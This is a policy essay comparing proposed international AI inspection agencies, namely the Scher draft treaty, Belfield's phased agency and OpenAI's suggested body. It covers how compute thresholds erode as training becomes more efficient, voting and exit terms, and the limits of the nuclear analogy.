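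Nobody knows exactly how fast training efficiency will improve. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If efficiency grows threefold a year, an equally capable model will take 10²⁶ / 3³ operations after three years, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. If it grows sixfold a year, the figure will be 10²⁶ / 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³. The table shows what each run would require if it lasted 90 days, at the chip speed assumed earlier and about one kilowatt per chip.

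| | Today | After three years at threefold | After three years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| H100s needed for 90 days | about 25,700 | about 950 | about 120 |
| Electrical power | 26 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 0.1 megawatts |

After about ten months at threefold, or six months at sixfold, a 90-day run for this model would need fewer than 10,000 H100s, the level below which satellites may miss a site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this level comes from a single study and does not establish the smallest site that outsiders could detect, so satellites might remain useful for longer. But after just under seven years at threefold, or a little over four at sixfold, sixteen chips would be enough, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves that number unmonitored.

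The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ training operations would also come to allow models as capable as those it rules out today. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model matching the one in the table would fit under the ceiling in about four years. At sixfold a year, it would fit in about two and a half. The draft's restrictions on dangerous AI research could slow this down, but inspectors would find them much harder to check than a limit on training, because some research needs only a few people and modest computers.

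The European Union faces pressure to raise its threshold instead. The computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, Ansari reports, and some researchers have recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A single threshold cannot both single out the largest models and mark a fixed level of danger for long, because the first purpose requires raising it as developers use more computing and the second requires lowering it as they use computing more efficiently.

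Inspectors would also have to account for the world's chips more precisely each year. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, which could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about two minutes. This capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it keeps growing at that rate for three more years while efficiency triples each year, the share of the world's computing needed to train the model in the table will shrink about a thousandfold, and the share that inspectors could safely leave unexplained would shrink with it.

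More states would also have to admit inspectors. With a cutoff of 26 megawatts, inspectors could concentrate on large sites, most of them in the United States and the rest in China and countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan. With a cutoff of one megawatt, many data centres in Germany and Britain might also qualify. Training runs above 10²³ operations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). A run of 4.6 × 10²³ operations might therefore cost a few million dollars, which a university or a small government could afford.

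At the International Atomic Energy Agency's average cost per site, inspecting every American AI data centre would cost over €540 million a year, more than the agency's regular budget.

Inspectors would then ask to enter universities in states that had nothing to inspect when they joined. These states would be opening their own sites to protect a limit that had once constrained only the leading powers, and they would have good reason to ask for something in return.

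## Proposed AI inspection agencies and the terms they offer unequal members

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would enter some universities from the start, and American and Chinese inspectors would have the final say. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from inspectors of both countries. Sixteen H100s can finish a run of that size in a week or two, so a laboratory in Brazil might need both approvals for a fairly modest experiment. In return, Brazil could buy AI chips that countries outside the agreement mostly could not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes leaving most universities alone and concentrating on a few very large companies. In May 2026, OpenAI backed the looser idea of an American-led body that China might join.

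### A council of two

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the draft's Executive Council. The council adopts the budget, approves every challenge inspection, and appoints the head of the technical body that does the daily work. It can also dismiss that person, which would take two votes, compared with the forty-eight that OPCW members cast to dismiss José Bustani. Its decisions need consensus, so each country has a veto. The two countries pay the whole regular budget. Other members pay nothing and have no vote, though the council may invite some of them to its discussions. Each of the other members also gets a representative in the division that decides which AI research is off limits, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

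Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons. Chemical weapons inspections go ahead by default, but these would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or an ally's. Any other member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. The consensus rule would apparently also let either power veto a finding that it had broken the agreement.

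The council can amend the agreement for every member, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. Other members may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can act alone to change the training limit for thirty days. These rules would handle an outdated limit much better than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a single vote against defeats an amendment. But a small country might join because none of its computer clusters exceeded the threshold of sixteen chips, then find that two other governments had lowered it to eight, a number Scher and colleagues already mention as a possibility.

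If a member breaks the rules, the council can order extra monitoring, make it give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises any member to sabotage, seize or bomb the AI hardware of an offender, even one that never joined, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Few members could carry out such an attack, and most would have more reason to fear one.

A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than sixteen chips. The aim is to stop a member from leaving with what it has gained, as North Korea did. These terms might work on a middle-sized state, but the United States would have to dismantle most of the world's AI computing power under Chinese supervision, and a government that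 had decided to leave would be unlikely to do that. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to exit are difficult in practice. They suggest that the United States and China could also install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues propose copying its nuclear arrangement for AI. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

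### An agency that grows out of national rules

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes starting with national regulation. Each government would make its own companies announce large training runs, submit to safety tests and open their data centres to auditors. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor those rules. It would begin by testing models through the network of state AI institutes and try out data-centre inspections only in its fifth phase. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let a state import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that state's rules. Belfield thinks this could take years or decades.

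Belfield wants inspections to concentrate on training runs larger than any yet carried out, which meant about 10²⁶ operations when he was writing. He expects governments to raise that threshold as models grow. This would limit the agency's attention to between five and ten of the world's biggest companies. Few members would ever be inspected, and small states would be spared, but a rising threshold would miss models that become dangerous with less computing. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

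The plan also depends on the United States, whose policy has since changed. In 2024, Belfield could cite a federal rule requiring American developers to report their largest training runs. Federal testing is now voluntary, so the United States might fail the certification it would be asking other countries to pass. It could demand an exemption because American companies design most of the chips, but that would weaken its case for holding anyone else to the rule.

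Under Belfield's proposals, China would join late, if at all. The agency would grow from cooperation among American allies, and the Secure Chips Agreement would build on the export controls that already keep advanced chips from China. Belfield also proposes a joint American and allied project to train frontier AI, whose last phase would be agreements with adversaries.

### The body OpenAI suggested

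As Donald Trump arrived in China for talks, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that the company supports a global AI governance body led by the US, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. He compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested building it by linking the US government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. This could happen quickly because many of those institutes already exist. But they test models with the developers' permission, and OpenAI, as a developer, has an obvious interest in whether a new body would need that permission too. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because China would be joining a body led by its main rival, whereas no single country leads the nuclear agency.

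In the table, "open" marks a term that Lehane's reported remarks did not settle.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins first | The United States and China | American allies, through the network of AI institutes | Countries with AI institutes |
| Who is inspected | Every site with more than sixteen advanced AI chips | Mainly the largest developers | Open |
| Who votes and pays | The two council members do both | The nuclear agency is the general model | The United States leads; votes and budget open |
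| What members without frontier AI receive | Chips, continued use of existing AI, protection from rivals' AI | Chips, research and a share of AI's benefits | Help with building safer systems; details open |
| How rules change | The council agrees | Governments raise the training threshold as models grow | Open |
| What follows a breach | Extra monitoring, sanctions, finally attack | Loss of advanced chip imports | Open |
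| What follows exit | A year's notice, then no large clusters | Loss of imports, since only certified states qualify | Open |
| Other points left open | Who else joins the council, how the two split the budget, technical annexes | How soon each phase comes, whether training will need prior approval | Whether Washington would accept China as a member |

### What might keep unequal members in

Many states that cannot make their own AI chips would remain members if chip sales were tied to membership. The draft by Scher and colleagues would normally let members sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders, though outsiders could still rent computing from a member. But a country that lost its supply would run short of chips only slowly. If it had been replacing a fifth of its chips each year, it would still have 60% of them after two years. A government that expects to need many more chips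 will worry about a cutoff more than one that already has enough.

The draft's chip terms are mixed for China. China could normally buy the American chips that Washington now denies it, which would please Beijing and alarm many in Washington. But transfers of chipmaking machines, even within China, would need American consent, and the draft restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. Unlike a limit on training alone, this agreement would give China more foreign chips and make it harder for China to replace them with its own. Belfield's version offers China even less, and might push it to sell chips to countries that dislike the agency's terms.

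Many states would want help using AI, as well as chips. Belfield's agency would have a dual mandate much like the nuclear agency's, to spread the benefits of AI and to check its safety. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not set up a programme of technical help or entitle members to use models that other members have trained. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal falls in between. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, its members would regulate frontier developers, share AI's benefits broadly and jointly withhold key inputs from non-members.

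Sharing chips would make inspection harder. If members set aside 1% of the world's AI computing power, about 171,000 H100s by the Stanford count, and divided it among 150 states, each would receive 1,140. That is enough to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in about twenty days, so the agency would have up to 150 new sites to inspect. It could keep the chips in a few monitored data centres and let members use them over the internet, but the host could then cut off their access. Sharing safety technology is difficult too. Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing complex technology requires a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

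Duties scaled to capacity would suit states with little AI. Under the draft, a country with no cluster above sixteen chips has nothing to register and nothing to pay. It must still assign an agency to police AI research, punish violations, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which is a lot of work for a small government with few AI researchers. Growing states may like the arrangement least, because a country that built its first national cluster would have to admit foreign inspectors. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security, many of which belong to the great powers. Scher and colleagues concede that this could damage the agreement if members thought it unfair.

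A small founding group can decide quickly. If each member independently blocked one proposal in ten, a council of two would pass 81% of proposals and a council of ten only 35%. But the founders would soon need other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause a couple of years before somebody else did. The Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, could ask for a council seat as a condition of joining, and would have less leverage once it was inside. A country with nothing the founders needed would have to accept terms that two others had written, and a large one such as India might refuse.

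Starting with American allies postpones the argument with China without settling it. The United States made a similar offer to a rival in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

Separate checks by the great powers would reassure them but worry nearly everyone else. Under the draft, the United States and China each verify compliance using their own intelligence services, and the technical body must give them everything it learns, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe that both countries will insist on this, and they are probably right. In Iraq, however, Hans Blix refused to give governments any intelligence in return for theirs. A French or Indian developer that had to show inspectors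 its training code could reasonably fear that two foreign intelligence services would learn its methods. Other members have no matching right to the evidence, so if Washington and Beijing chose to overlook each other's violations, the rest would have little evidence to support an objection.

### When a state refuses the rules

Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports such an agency but thinks it would not be enough. He argues that most governments already agree, for example, that AI should not go rogue or make biological weapons easy to build. An agency that checked everyone against a bare minimum of safety would ease the pressure on competitors somewhat. But it could not settle what to do when a state refused to follow the rules, or when the rules did not cover a problem because members had agreed only on the worst cases. Iran was bombed even though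 hardly anyone doubted the nuclear agency's main conclusions about it.

Governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not easily establish. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects AI to have its own version. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had disabled a safety feature because it was slowing automated research.

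He also warns that a crisis over AI could leave very little time to negotiate. The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year away from a bomb. If its owners expelled the inspectors, a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which the draft would allow, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours at the chip speed assumed earlier. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint. A run a hundred times larger would take only about 23 days. Scher and colleagues accept that this time is short because their agreement lets the chips exist. Eliminating the chips and the factories might extend it to a decade or more, but they were not convinced that this would justify losing the chips' other uses.

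If a state refuses to comply, they propose escalating pressure, with sabotage and air strikes as the last resort. That might deter a small country, but nobody would lightly bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons, so Brundage's question remains open for the two members that matter most. An agency could still be useful. Brundage thinks the crisis over Iran might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived, and that deal needed inspectors. He also hopes AI systems could do some of the auditing fast enough to keep up, but says nobody knows for which risks this would work.

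### Whether only one side would comply

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat (NIPP (2026)). It says American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would bind them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, told Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

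This objection is strong against any agreement under which each government polices its own companies, but weaker against the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. The Soviet example even supports their proposal, because Moscow accepted resident American inspectors at Votkinsk. Outsiders can only guess whether Beijing intends to cheat.

The objection is harder to answer for hidden sites, where inspectors would depend partly on whistleblowers. An American engineer could report a secret training run at much less personal risk than a Chinese one. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage, but this would help only those who managed to get out.

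### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

All of these proposals borrow from nuclear institutions, and many scholars think the comparison is poor. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it changes faster than institutions can respond, and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

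Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows them plans that went wrong, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but governments that want to copy an institution still need to know which parts of it would work.

Controls on physical supplies might work better for AI than they did for nuclear technology. Belfield notes that each item the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips are harder to detect, though, because they are not radioactive. The bigger difference is that anyone can copy a trained model, so a state that left an AI agency could surrender every large cluster and still keep its best model on a few drives. The draft by Scher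 and colleagues limits how far anyone may retrain older models, but by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded its training ceiling, and the public could download many of them.

Some of the scholars Hatz reviews would combine features of several institutions instead of copying one. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would allow some spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use, and share the benefits with others. It might need less intrusive monitoring than the other designs, but it could also reproduce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states with the technology and states without it.

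Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what would make their rivalry stable. If they are right, a council of two powers would have to wait, while an agency of American allies could start sooner but would have no inspectors in China.
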